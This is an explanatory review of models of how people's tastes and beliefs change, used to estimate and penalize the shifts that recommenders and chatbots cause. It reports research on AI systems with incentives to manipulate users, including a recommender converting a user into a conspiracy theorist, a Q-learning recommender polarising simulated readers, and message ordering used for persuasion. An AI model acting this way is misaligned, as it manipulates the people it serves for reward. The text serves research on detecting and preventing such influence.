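# Models of how human preferences and beliefs change, for estimating the shifts an AI system causes

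## What an induced shift is and why a penalty needs a prediction

Models of preference and belief change describe, mathematically or computationally, how a person's tastes and opinions develop over time. Psychologists and economists built the older ones to explain habit, advertising and persuasion. AI researchers now use such models more narrowly, to estimate how much of a change in a person comes from an AI system they use. These systems are mostly recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or songs a platform shows each user, and chatbots built on large language models.

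Engineers usually score a recommender on clicks or viewing time, and often score a chatbot on approving ratings. These scores don't account for how the system changes the user. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, so long as the user stays engaged. One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the system's objective for the shift it causes in people. That shift can't be observed directly, because it is the difference between how a person would develop with the system and how the same person would develop without it. Someone has to predict both, and the penalty can be no better than those predictions.

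### Preferences, beliefs and the traces they leave

A preference is what a person values among options at a given time, and modellers treat it as a hidden quantity that drives choices. A belief is what a person takes to be true, and how confidently. Observers have to infer both from behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and minutes watched, and from reported attitudes, which are the answers people give when asked what they think or want.

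Suppose a woman who buys the same sunscreen every summer reads in a newspaper that it contains an ingredient she is allergic to, and stops buying it. Her belief about the product has changed, but her taste has not. She still wants a sunscreen that smells pleasant and causes no rash, and if the newspaper printed a correction, she would probably go back to the old brand. Now suppose a music service keeps adding bebop to a man's playlists. It irritates him in the first week, but by the sixth he is looking for more of it. A correction would not undo this, because his taste changed through hearing the music rather than through learning a fact about it.

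A sales log looks the same for the reader and for somebody who just stopped liking the smell, but the difference matters when setting a penalty. A system that tells people true and useful things will often change their choices, so a designer who penalizes every changed choice penalizes the system for informing people.

Changes in preference can't always be separated cleanly from changes in belief. The bebop listener may also have learned what to listen for, which is partly a matter of belief. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology and economics and describes preferences as layered, running from momentary wants through practical goals to identities and values. On this view, the reader's loyalty to a brand was only a means to a goal, and people readily change such means while keeping the goal. How deep a change goes is therefore distinct from how much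 behaviour it alters.

Identical behaviour can also come from different kinds of people. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two hypothetical students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to read an article on federal politics if the system offers one next.

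A team that surveys users before and after a month with an assistant should expect some answers to change even if the assistant had no effect. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 such pairs, six of which appeared in every session with their details reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average they changed their answer to a repeated pair around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder, although the study used no AI system to influence them. Some participants seem to have changed how they decided, for instance by weighing fewer factors as the sessions went on, while other participants' changes looked random,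 as tiredness or inattention would produce.

The survey may itself cause some of the shift. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when the description gave the survival rate than when it gave the equivalent death rate. In other experiments they cite, expressed preferences depended on whether people had to choose, rate or price the options. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference already intervenes in it.

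### A difference between two courses

A policy is the rule that determines what an AI system shows, says or does next. The baseline is the course a person's preferences or beliefs would have taken without the system, or under some reference policy. The induced shift is the difference between the person's preferences or beliefs under the system and that baseline.

Take a person whose support for some public policy stands at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the next month the news and conversations with friends would have carried it to 53. With an AI assistant in use as well, it reaches 58. The visible change is 8 points, but 3 of them would have come anyway, so the induced shift is 5. The two quantities can come apart much further than this:

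| Support at the start | A month later without the assistant | A month later with it | Visible change | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | 58 | 8 | 5 |
| 50 | 46 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 58 | 58 | 8 | 0 |

An assistant can thus affect someone whose opinion never moved, if that opinion would have fallen to 46 without the assistant. A person's opinion can also change a lot while they are using an assistant without the assistant having caused the change.

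A person spends the month either with the assistant or without it, so only one of the two courses takes place. Randomised experiments get round this for groups. Researchers give the assistant to a random half of a sample, withhold it from the other half and compare the averages. The gap estimates the average treatment effect, which is the average difference an intervention makes to an outcome. It does not recover the missing 53 for any particular person, and it can hide individual shifts. If an assistant pushes half its users up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the average effect is zero.

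Estimating the shift is harder for a penalty used in training, because neither course has happened yet, so both the 58 and the 53 must be predicted. The training procedure tries many candidate policies, most of which will never interact with a real user, and each one needs a value for the penalty.

The simplest baseline is the person's initial state, which requires no forecast of how the person would change without the system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that people change without being manipulated, and often for the better, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. In the worked example, an initial-state baseline would penalize the assistant for all 8 points. Worse, it would reward an assistant for keeping the person at 50 when they would otherwise have drifted to 53, which is itself a form of influence. Krueger,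 Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, similarly distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They argue that the first is often better, because good arguments and new evidence ought to be able to change people's minds.

A baseline without the system avoids this objection, but it is often unclear what "without" means. Someone who lacks the assistant might use a search engine, ask a colleague or open a rival product. If a search engine would have moved the person to 57, the shift relative to that alternative is 1 point, not 5. Designers can instead name a reference policy, such as a recommender that picks items at random. The size of an induced shift is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline, and it doesn't show whether the shift was bad.

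### The penalised objective and the model behind it

Written out, the objective is short:

J(π) = V(π) − λ · D(π)

Here π is a candidate policy and V(π) is its expected task value, such as the engagement or ratings it would earn. D(π) is the predicted size of the shift the policy induces, summed over people and time. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much task value the designer will give up to avoid one unit of shift. Suppose a persuasive policy has a task value of 100 and shifts people by 5 points, while a blander one has a value of 92 and shifts them by 1. With λ at 1, the persuasive policy wins by 95 to 91. With λ at 3, the blander one wins by 89 to 85, and the two tie when λ is 2. The right choice depends on an accurate D. If the model mistakenly predicts a shift of 1 for both policies, the persuasive one wins at any λ.

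In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues in effect subtract a penalty for shift, although they write their objective as a sum. They measure the distance between two courses using the items the user picks under the policy. The distance is the value of those items to the user as shaped by the system, minus their value to the user on a course the designers consider safe. They use two safe courses, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop under a random recommender. Their objective is engagement as the shifted user values it, plus weighted terms for how each of the two unshifted versions of the user would value the same items. Subtracting λ₁ and λ₂ times the two distances from engagement leaves (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) times engagement, plus λ₁ and λ₂ times the two alternative valuations. Dividing by (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) gives their formula, provided that λ₁ and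 λ₂ sum to less than 1. The equal weighting in their experiments corresponds to setting both λ₁ and λ₂ to one third.

To compute D at all, the designer needs a user dynamics model, which predicts how a person's preferences or beliefs change in response to what a system does. Any such model has three parts:

- The hidden state holds whatever about the person matters for the forecast. In the 2022 model this includes a list of numbers for the user's tastes, and can include other things such as what the user expects to see next.
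- The rule of change gives the probability of each next hidden state, given the present one and what the system has just shown.
- The choice model links the hidden preferences to the choices that an observer can see.

Without the choice model, an analyst can't use data to learn about the other two parts, because the data record choices, not preferences. A common form makes the probability of picking an item proportional to e raised to the power βv, where v is the item's value to the person and β sets how consistently the person follows their own values. Suppose one article is worth one unit more than its only rival. The person picks it about 73% of the time if β is 1 and about 98% of the time if β is 4. A rise in clicks from 73% to 98% could therefore mean that the person has come to like the article more, or only that they have become more consistent. Which explanation the analyst reports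 depends on what the model assumes about β.

### When the reward function itself can change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function that says how good each step is. A single function makes sense for a video game, where the score means the same thing from start to finish. It makes less sense when the reward stands for what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the framework to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which they write as ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

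- S is the set of states s, the situation outside the person, such as the conversation so far.
- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states. A single one, θ, covers everything inside the person that affects how they evaluate what happens, which may include preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions a open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the person's cognitive state becomes θ′, given the present s and θ and the action a.
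- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from s to s′ by action a, as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it. There is one such function for every θ in Θ.

The important change is that θ appears inside T, which means the system's actions can change the person and, as a result, the standard for judging its later actions.

In the main example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Without exposure, Bob would never want to see this content, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants it. The reward for exposure is −100 at the first step, as judged by the original Bob, and +100 at every later step, as judged by the converted Bob. If the reward for leaving him alone is zero, the running total for exposure is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of these rewards, each judged by Bob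 as he is at that step, will convert him whenever it plans three or more steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues use the same formalism to define influence. They compare policies with an inaction policy, π_noop, that always does nothing. The course of θ under π_noop is called the natural reward evolution, and it is a probability distribution over possible courses because people develop partly by chance. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. This definition only determines whether there is influence, so a designer who wants to penalize influence by its size has to add a measure of distance between the two distributions. The DR-MDP also has no choice model, because Carroll and colleagues take the reward functions and their dynamics as known. They acknowledge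 that in practice someone would have to learn them, and that the inaction policy is hard to define in some settings.

Even if we count θ as part of the state and keep one reward function that depends on it, we still have to choose whose judgement scores a step that changes the person. The 2024 paper discusses this alternative to the extra machinery in an appendix. The most natural reading uses the judgement of the person as they are at each moment, which is the same rule that leads to Bob's conversion.

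Beliefs raise a different difficulty. The formalism allows θ to contain them, so the reader who gave up her sunscreen could count as having a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues find this way of speaking strange and would generally prefer to model beliefs separately. They add that moving beliefs out of θ does not solve the problem, because the designer must then choose an objective that gives the system no incentive to deceive people. They also doubt that anyone can fully separate preferences from the rest of a person's cognitive state, so in practice θ will often be a mixture.

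### Why shifting people can pay

Krueger and colleagues start from a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Changing users usually lowers reward at first, because the content that changes them may attract few clicks, and the gain comes later. A system rewarded only for the next click gains nothing from this, while one rewarded for total clicks over many weeks may gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a causal path in which a recommendation alters the user's interests, the altered interests produce different clicks, and the clicks are the reward. Training for long-run reward strengthens whatever raises that reward, and nothing in the usual set-up excludes raising it by changing the user's interests. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simplified case with two possible reward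 functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that if the average reward after the change exceeds the best average available without it, then every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough.

Simulations give limited support for this. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The recommender made 30 consecutive recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence learning their preferences. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It did so because opposing content in this simulation makes users favour their own side more strongly, which raised the return on left-wing articles afterwards. The learned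 policy exploited every type of user in this way except centrists. The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, with some support from studies of social media. The result is evidence that a learning system will find and use such an effect where one exists, but it doesn't show how strongly real people respond.

A short planning horizon does not reliably prevent a system from shifting its users. Clickbait brings an immediate reward but reduces the user's trust later, so in the example of Carroll and colleagues a recommender that plans one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead does not. The horizon a designer sets may also differ from the one that training rewards. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would raise the system's score but the system would not learn it. They took short-sighted learners with a hidden incentive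 to shift users and added an outer procedure that regularly replaced the weakest learners with copies of the strongest. In their toy news recommender, which again had the shifts built in, users' interests then drifted faster and further, though only among learners with a prediction accuracy above 60%. The performance measure was the same with and without the outer procedure.

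## Hand-built models of how exposure changes tastes

Krueger and colleagues wrote their own rule for how the users in their simulations change, as did Kasirzadeh and Evans. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues argue that modellers should take such rules from experimental psychology instead of choosing a formula for its convenience.

Curmei and colleagues propose a four-step method. The modeller names a psychological effect and reviews the evidence for it, writes the effect as a formula, works out what the formula predicts under different recommenders, and compares the predictions with data from a working system. Curmei and colleagues applied the first three steps to three effects and left the comparison with data to others.

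In all three formulas, a person's taste at step t is a list of numbers, p_t, and the item shown at that step is a list of the same length, q_t. The entries might stand for genres or themes. The person's rating of the item, r_t, is the sum of the products of matching entries, plus some random noise. A single number is enough to show how the rules work. If bebop is at 1 and country ballads are at −1, then, ignoring noise, a listener with a taste of 0.5 rates bebop at 0.5 and ballads at −0.5, and a listener at 0 is indifferent to both.

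Curmei and colleagues ran each rule with several recommenders. A random one picks each item with equal probability, a constant one repeats a single item, and a greedy one always shows the item it predicts the person will rate highest.

### Mere exposure

People tend to like things more the more often they meet them. In an experiment by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield that Curmei and colleagues cite, participants saw pictures of invented but plausible products in different proportions. Each further showing raised the attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The formula is:

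p_{t+1} = p_t + γ(q_t − p_t)

At each exposure, a person's taste moves a fraction γ of the distance to the item, where γ is between 0 and 1. The shift doesn't depend on the rating, so people's tastes move towards whatever they see, including things they dislike.

If a listener's taste for bebop starts at 0 and γ is 0.1, repeated plays raise it to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and to about 0.65 after ten plays. It would reach 0.40 after ten plays with γ at 0.05, and 0.89 with γ at 0.2, so the predicted shift from the same ten recommendations more than doubles across a plausible range of rates. The product experiment doesn't narrow that range much, because we can't calculate a rate from a gain of 0.2 points without knowing the level the person's rating is approaching. For someone who starts at 4 on the seven-point scale, a first step of 0.2 points implies a γ of about 0.07 if the rating is approaching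 7, and 0.2 if it is approaching 5.

Under constant recommendation, a person's taste converges on the repeated item. Greedy recommendation has the same result because the recommender soon settles on one item and repeats it. Under random recommendation, the person's taste drifts to the average of the catalogue and fluctuates around it. That average is zero in the simulations, so the person ends up with almost no preference. A listener who starts at 0.8 and hears bebop and ballads in random order falls, on average, to about 0.28 after ten plays. If people follow this rule, the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues use as a safe baseline changes their tastes a great deal.

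Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that assumes users' tastes are fixed when they are actually drawn towards what it shows. They find that the recommender can narrow users' tastes when it sticks more closely to its current best guesses, and does so less when it explores more. They derive this mathematically, assuming the pull towards recommended items.

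### Operant conditioning and the sign of surprise

People and animals repeat actions that turned out well and avoid those that turned out badly. Curmei and colleagues give no effect size for this tendency. In the experiment they consider most relevant, participants chose between two online shops that differed in things like price and shipping cost, and a significant fraction followed the incentives. The experiment measured choices, and the researchers acknowledge that treating the result as a change in preferences is a further assumption.

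Their formula compares each rating with what the person has come to expect:

s_t = arctan(r_t − r̄_t)

p_{t+1} = p_t + γ|s_t|(sign(s_t)·q_t − p_t)

Here r̄_t is a weighted average of past ratings, in which each step back in time multiplies the weight by a factor δ between 0 and 1. The surprise, s_t, moves the taste towards the item when it is positive and towards the item's opposite when it is negative.

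The paper prints surprise as the past average minus the current rating, but the formula above reverses this because only the reversed order fits the paper's verbal account. Taken literally, the printed version would make better-than-expected content repel people. That contradicts both the psychology and the researchers' description of their simulations, in which a well-liked early item produces a positive surprise and attracts the user. Curmei's doctoral thesis, *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* (2024), repeats the printed version.

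Suppose a listener whose taste is at 0.5 hears bebop, γ is 0.1 and there is no noise. If the past average is 0.2, the surprise is about 0.29 and the taste rises to 0.515. If the past average is 0.8, the surprise is about −0.29 and the taste falls to 0.456. The negative surprise moves the taste three times as far because the taste starts three times as far from the item's opposite as from the item. Curmei and colleagues note this asymmetry and doubt that real users show it.

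With a greedy recommender, the rule produces cycles. The user starts with no expectations, so the first item they like is a pleasant surprise. Their taste moves towards it, they rate it higher, and the recommender shows it again. Expectations then catch up, the surprise shrinks to nothing, and a slightly low rating turns it negative. Taste and ratings now fall faster than expectations, so each new rating disappoints more than the last, and the user loses almost all interest. Once expectations have dropped far enough, another item can surprise them and the cycle starts again. Constant recommendation produces similar swings. In the one-number example, random recommendation instead pushes the taste of a listener at 0.5 towards 1, because bebop is better than average and attracts them, while ballads are worse than average and repel them.

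Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological study that reports such cycles. They suggest that either recommenders are a kind of repeated stimulus that psychologists have not studied, or the formula is wrong.

### Hedonic adaptation

After a change in circumstances or a new pleasure, people's satisfaction tends to return to its usual level. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into it. In another, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days. The formula is a steady drift towards a set point, h:

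p_{t+1} = p_t + γ(h − p_t)

A taste follows the same path under random, constant and greedy recommendation, because the formula does not include the item shown. This fits the evidence poorly, since the listeners tired of a song as it played, whereas in the formula a taste returns to its set point at the same speed however often the song plays.

The adaptation rule is more useful when combined with mere exposure. Suppose the listener who starts at 0 hears bebop at every step, with an exposure rate of 0.1, and also adapts towards a set point of 0 at a rate of 0.05. Each step adds 0.1(1 − p) to the taste p and removes 0.05p. These balance when p is 0.1/0.15, so the taste never rises above about 0.67 however long the exposure lasts. When the bebop stops, the taste loses 5% of its value at each step, and half of the change is gone after about 13.5 steps. If the exposure stops when the taste is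 about 0.67, a penalty that adds up the shift over all later steps would come to about 13. Under mere exposure alone, the change would be permanent and the penalty would grow without end.

Adaptation also changes the baseline, because tastes can then move without the system. If people change only through exposure to recommended items, they stay where they started without the system, and all visible change counts as induced. With adaptation, a listener who starts at 0.4, with the same two rates and set point, would fall to 0.24 in ten steps without the system. With ten plays of bebop, the listener's taste reaches 0.61. The visible change is 0.21, but the induced shift, measured from 0.24, is 0.37.

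### Tastes without limit, and measures that miss the shift

Curmei and colleagues criticise a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues in which a user's interest in an item grows without bound as the item is recommended repeatedly. Suppose each play adds a fixed 0.1 to the taste instead of a tenth of the remaining distance. The taste then reaches 1 after ten plays and 10 after a hundred. In a model like this, the formula produces extreme tastes whenever exposure lasts long enough, so finding them in a simulation is not evidence that real recommenders produce them. Curmei and colleagues also cite audits of real platforms that did not find the strong extremism and polarisation that theoretical models imply.

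Their own rules avoid the problem because each step moves the taste part of the way towards a fixed point, which is the item, its opposite or the set point. They prove that any mix of the three rules keeps tastes bounded if the rates add up to no more than 1. The proof assumes that the surprise stays between −1 and 1, but the arctan function ranges between about −1.57 and 1.57. This makes no difference at the rate of 0.1 that they simulate.

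A model that keeps tastes bounded can still be implausible. Curmei and colleagues write that a model is unlikely to match reality if its users end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. Mere exposure combined with a greedy recommender produces this outcome, so by their standard, mere exposure can't be a complete account of how people respond to recommendations.

The simulations are more persuasive as a warning about how companies evaluate recommenders. If tastes are fixed, a recommender achieves the best possible trade-off between engagement and diversity by choosing each item with a probability proportional to e raised to a multiple of its predicted rating. Curmei and colleagues changed this recommender to show only items in the direction the user's estimated taste had just moved. When simulated users' tastes followed the mere-exposure rule, the altered version achieved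 both higher ratings and more varied consumption, because it moved their tastes through different parts of the catalogue. An engineer who checked only those two measures would therefore choose the recommender that changes its users more.

### Biased assimilation

Mere exposure predicts that people warm to content they dislike. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, start from the opposite assumption, which they take from research on opinion polarisation. People move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, an effect called biased assimilation:

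p̃_{t+1} = p_t + η_t(p_t · q_t)q_t, and then p_{t+1} = p̃_{t+1}/‖p̃_{t+1}‖

The term p_t · q_t is the person's affinity for the item, and η_t sets how strongly they respond. The second step rescales the taste to length 1. Items also have length 1, so affinity is the cosine of the angle between taste and item. It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

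If a system keeps showing the same item, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between the person and the item by 1 + η. (The paper's statement of this result omits a square that appears in the proof, and the numbers here follow the proof.) A person who starts 60° from an item has an affinity of 0.5 for it. With η at 0.1, the angle falls to about 34° and the affinity rises to 0.83 after ten showings, and the affinity is above 0.99 after thirty. Someone who starts 120° away moves in the other direction and ends up exactly opposed to the item. Mere exposure and biased assimilation therefore give opposite predictions for a left-wing reader who sees right-wing articles. The polarising effect that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulation resembles biased assimilation.

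This makes a single user very easy to please. Repeatedly recommending any item within 90° of their taste makes them like it. Dean and Morgenstern measure performance by regret, the gap between the best possible affinity, 1, and the affinity achieved, added up over all recommendations. In the 60° example, regret levels off at about 4.5, however many recommendations the system makes. A system that doesn't know which side the user is on can try one of two opposing items for a while and switch to the other if the ratings are poor. High ratings in this model are therefore weak evidence that a system has found what people originally wanted. When each user gets the nearest available item, the tastes of everyone near that item converge on it and lose their differences, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

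They then ask how a recommender could leave tastes unchanged. Showing only the closest item fails, because the taste moves to that item and stays there. A random mix of items can work. Suppose two items lie 30° either side of a person's taste and the system shows them equally often. While the taste is in the middle, the two pulls cancel. If it drifts towards one item, the other pulls harder and brings it back. This happens because an item's sideways pull is strongest at 45°. A closer item has little distance left to close, and a more distant one has little affinity with the taste. If the items are 60° either side, the nearer one pulls harder after a drift, and the taste moves further from the middle. Two equally likely items can therefore hold a taste in place only if both are within 45° of it.

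For larger catalogues, Dean and Morgenstern choose the probabilities using the matrix Σ, the average of q qᵀ over the mix. The taste settles along the dominant eigenvector of Σ, the direction that the mix reinforces most, so the designer picks probabilities that align this direction with the person's initial taste. A standard optimisation program can check whether such probabilities exist. If they do, the total departure from the initial taste grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations.

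The guarantee holds only if the catalogue contains suitable items around the person's taste and the designer knows that taste, although each recommendation used to learn it also changes it. People must also become less responsive over time, with η_t shrinking roughly as 1/t. If η stays constant, every item shifts the taste slightly and it never settles, although it can stay close to the goal when η is small. That goal is the initial-state baseline. The usual objection to this baseline is that people change even without recommendations, which is true of real people but not of people in the model.

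### What real users show

The main advantage of hand-built rules is that anyone can read them and see what evidence would count against them. For example, mere exposure predicts fairly steady ratings even as the content changes, while operant conditioning predicts that ratings will swing.

The rates are much harder to defend. Most of the adaptation studies that Curmei and colleagues cite lasted around a minute or less, and none of the formulas specifies how long a step is. Half of the change in the bebop example fades in about two weeks if a step is a day, but within an hour if a step is four minutes, the length of a song. Other researchers can also end up citing guesses as facts. *Ads that Stick* (Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) uses the three effects to schedule adverts and credits Curmei and colleagues with a real-world value of 0.98 for the decay factor δ, but Curmei and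 colleagues fitted nothing to real users. The advert schedules have outperformed others only inside the model that produced them.

The closest test on real behaviour comes from the music service Deezer. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, followed about 52,000 users and the tracks released in August 2022, and counted a track as listened to if the user played more than 80% of it. They grouped user-track pairs by total number of exposures, from 5 to 50. In every group, users listened to about 62% of tracks on first exposure. The share then rose to a peak and declined in the three groups with 17 or more exposures, but only declined in the group with 5 to 16.

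Neither pattern fits the linear mere-exposure rule, in which liking for a repeated item never falls. Sguerra and colleagues also object that the rule moves a person's whole taste towards each new item, so that discovering the Rolling Stones would make someone care less about the Beatles. Their alternative changes only the distance between the user and the track being played, lets that distance recover as memories fade, and makes interest highest at a middle distance. Its predictions of whether a user would listen to a track had a balanced accuracy of 64%, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for assuming that users would do what they did the previous time.

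These data don't establish that exposure caused the rise in interest. Only someone who wants to hear a track again will reach 40 exposures to it, so grouping by the final number of exposures partly selects for people whose interest grew. The logs also don't record whether the user or the platform chose each song.

*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, a 2025 laboratory study, suggests that the formulas leave something out. Participants heard songs with recommendations from three systems that differed in accuracy.

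The 2025 study found that a recommendation shifted people's ratings of the songs, and did so more when they trusted the system. A fixed rate γ cannot vary with trust. The study did not test what repeated exposure does over weeks, and no one seems to have published a test of the three rules themselves on real users by late 2026. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the general difficulty: simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold outside them, while experiments on live platforms usually observe people only briefly.

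Exposure may also reveal a taste instead of changing it. Curmei and colleagues assume that people already have preferences about items they have never seen. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) gives a theoretical model of a consumer who is unsure what she likes and learns from how much she enjoys each thing she tries. A provider can speed up her learning by offering goods one at a time, or halt it with bundles that never surprise her. A listener who comes to love bebop after ten plays might have had that taste all along. If so, the plays changed her belief about what she likes, and a designer whose model includes tastes but not beliefs about them would wrongly penalise the system for shifting her preferences.

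## Hand-built models of how messages change beliefs

To avoid that mistake, a designer needs a rule for beliefs as well as one for tastes. The usual reference is Bayes' rule, which gives the confidence a person ought to have in a claim after meeting new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

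Suppose a resident gives even odds to the claim that a new tram line would reduce traffic in her town. She reads a study whose result is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A second, independent study that supports the claim equally strongly raises them to 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and it doesn't matter which study she reads first. If the second study is a reprint of the first, she should stay at 60%, because a reprint adds no evidence.

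### Averaging and repetition

Many beliefs are positions on a scale rather than yes-or-no claims. The psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people combine such positions by weighted averaging:

b₁ = (w₀b₀ + ws) / (w₀ + w)

Here b₀ is the person's initial belief and w₀ is its weight, and s is the position a message supports and w is the message's weight. A credible source can raise w without changing s. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) describe a version in which credibility sets each source's weight, so a more credible source leaves the others a smaller share of the total weight.

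Say the resident rates the tram's benefits at 50 out of 100, with weight 4. She hears an argument worth 80, with weight 1, and moves to (200 + 80)/5, which is 56. If she hears the same argument again and counts it again, she moves to (200 + 160)/6, which is 60. After ten hearings she is at about 71.

A Bayesian who recognised the repetition would stay at 56. The averaging itself can be Bayesian, since someone who treats her belief as the average of four equally reliable estimates, and the argument as a fifth, also arrives at 56. The models differ only in whether she notices that she has heard the argument before. If a chatbot makes the same point ten times, the predicted shift is 6 points if she notices and 21 if she doesn't.

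### Order effects

Averaging gives the same answer in any order if the weights accumulate. The belief-adjustment model of Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) does not. In this model, people revise their current belief after each item, by an amount that depends on where the belief stands. In its simplest form, with the belief b between 0 and 1, the rule is:

- after an argument of strength c against the claim, b becomes b − cb
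- after an argument of strength f for the claim, b becomes b + f(1 − b)

The same counterargument therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to test this assumption in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and hears one argument on each side, both of strength 0.5. If the supporting argument comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later argument has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. With arguments of strength 0.2, the two orders end at 0.48 and 0.52, a gap of only 0.04 instead of 0.25. Two arguments on the same side produce no order effect, because each moves the belief a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 0 or 1.

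*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that support much of this. Participants showed recency effects when the evidence conflicted, and stronger ones when the conflicting items were further apart. These effects persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task.

Other studies find the reverse. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* cites research in which people formed a better impression of someone when the favourable adjectives came first, and notes that studies of causal judgement have found both patterns. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, the predicted effect depends partly on whether people report a belief after every item or only at the end. Chatbot users do both, since some state a view at every turn and others mostly read. If later messages have more influence, a policy can shift people further just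 by putting its favoured argument last, so a penalty has to account for the order of messages as well as their content.

### Staying close to a first opinion

In all the rules so far, enough one-sided messages can carry a person the whole way. The Friedkin–Johnsen model (1990) adds a permanent pull back to the person's first opinion. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes this first opinion as private and fixed, while the opinion a person expresses changes under the influence of others. For one person and one assistant, the model becomes:

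x_{t+1} = λ[(1 − a)x_t + am] + (1 − λ)x_1

The person's initial opinion is x_1, the assistant's position is m, and the share of attention the assistant gets is a. The person's susceptibility λ ranges from 0, for someone whose opinion never changes, to 1.

Suppose the resident starts at 50, the assistant argues for 80, λ is 0.8 and a is 0.25. She moves to 56 after one round, just as she did under averaging, and to 59.6 after two, but she never gets past 65. When the assistant stops, a fifth of her remaining shift disappears each round. If λ is 1, there is no pull toward her starting point, and she approaches 80. This special case is the older DeGroot model, which has the same form as mere exposure when the message is constant.

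A person can also return to an old opinion because she forgets what she heard. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) derives a Friedkin–Johnsen step from a model in which an agent accumulates evidence and gradually forgets it. With the averaging example's weights and 30% forgetting per step, the resident's opinion would settle at about 64. Forgetting and stubbornness produce nearly the same course of opinion, but a reminder should have more effect on someone who has forgotten an argument than on someone who is stubborn.

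We know little about the value of λ for real people. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the shortage of data on how real people's opinions change over time a fundamental obstacle. Surveys are too infrequent, laboratory groups are small and artificial, and outside events disturb opinions on social media. The paper therefore fits the model to groups of language models, and finds average susceptibilities of 0.82 to 0.98. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model as a standard for comparing the opinions of simulated users. Agreement between the model and the simulated users doesn't establish that either resembles people.

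### Three theories without a settled equation

The best-known psychological accounts of persuasion are verbal theories. Each one names something about the person that the formulas above leave out.

The elaboration likelihood model of Richard Petty and John Cacioppo holds that people think carefully about a message only when they are motivated and able to. If they do, the quality of the argument matters most. Otherwise they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Changes that come from careful thought should also last longer. A user model would need a variable e for how much the person is thinking, and the weight of a message could be eq + (1 − e)c, where q is the quality of the argument and c is the strength of the cues. A weak argument from an expert, with q at 0.2 and c at 0.9, gets a weight of 0.27 from a careful reader (e = 0.9) and 0.83 from a distracted one (e = 0.1). But adding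 the two influences this way is not a requirement of the theory. Under the theory, expertise can also make people pay closer attention, in which case it would affect e as well as c.

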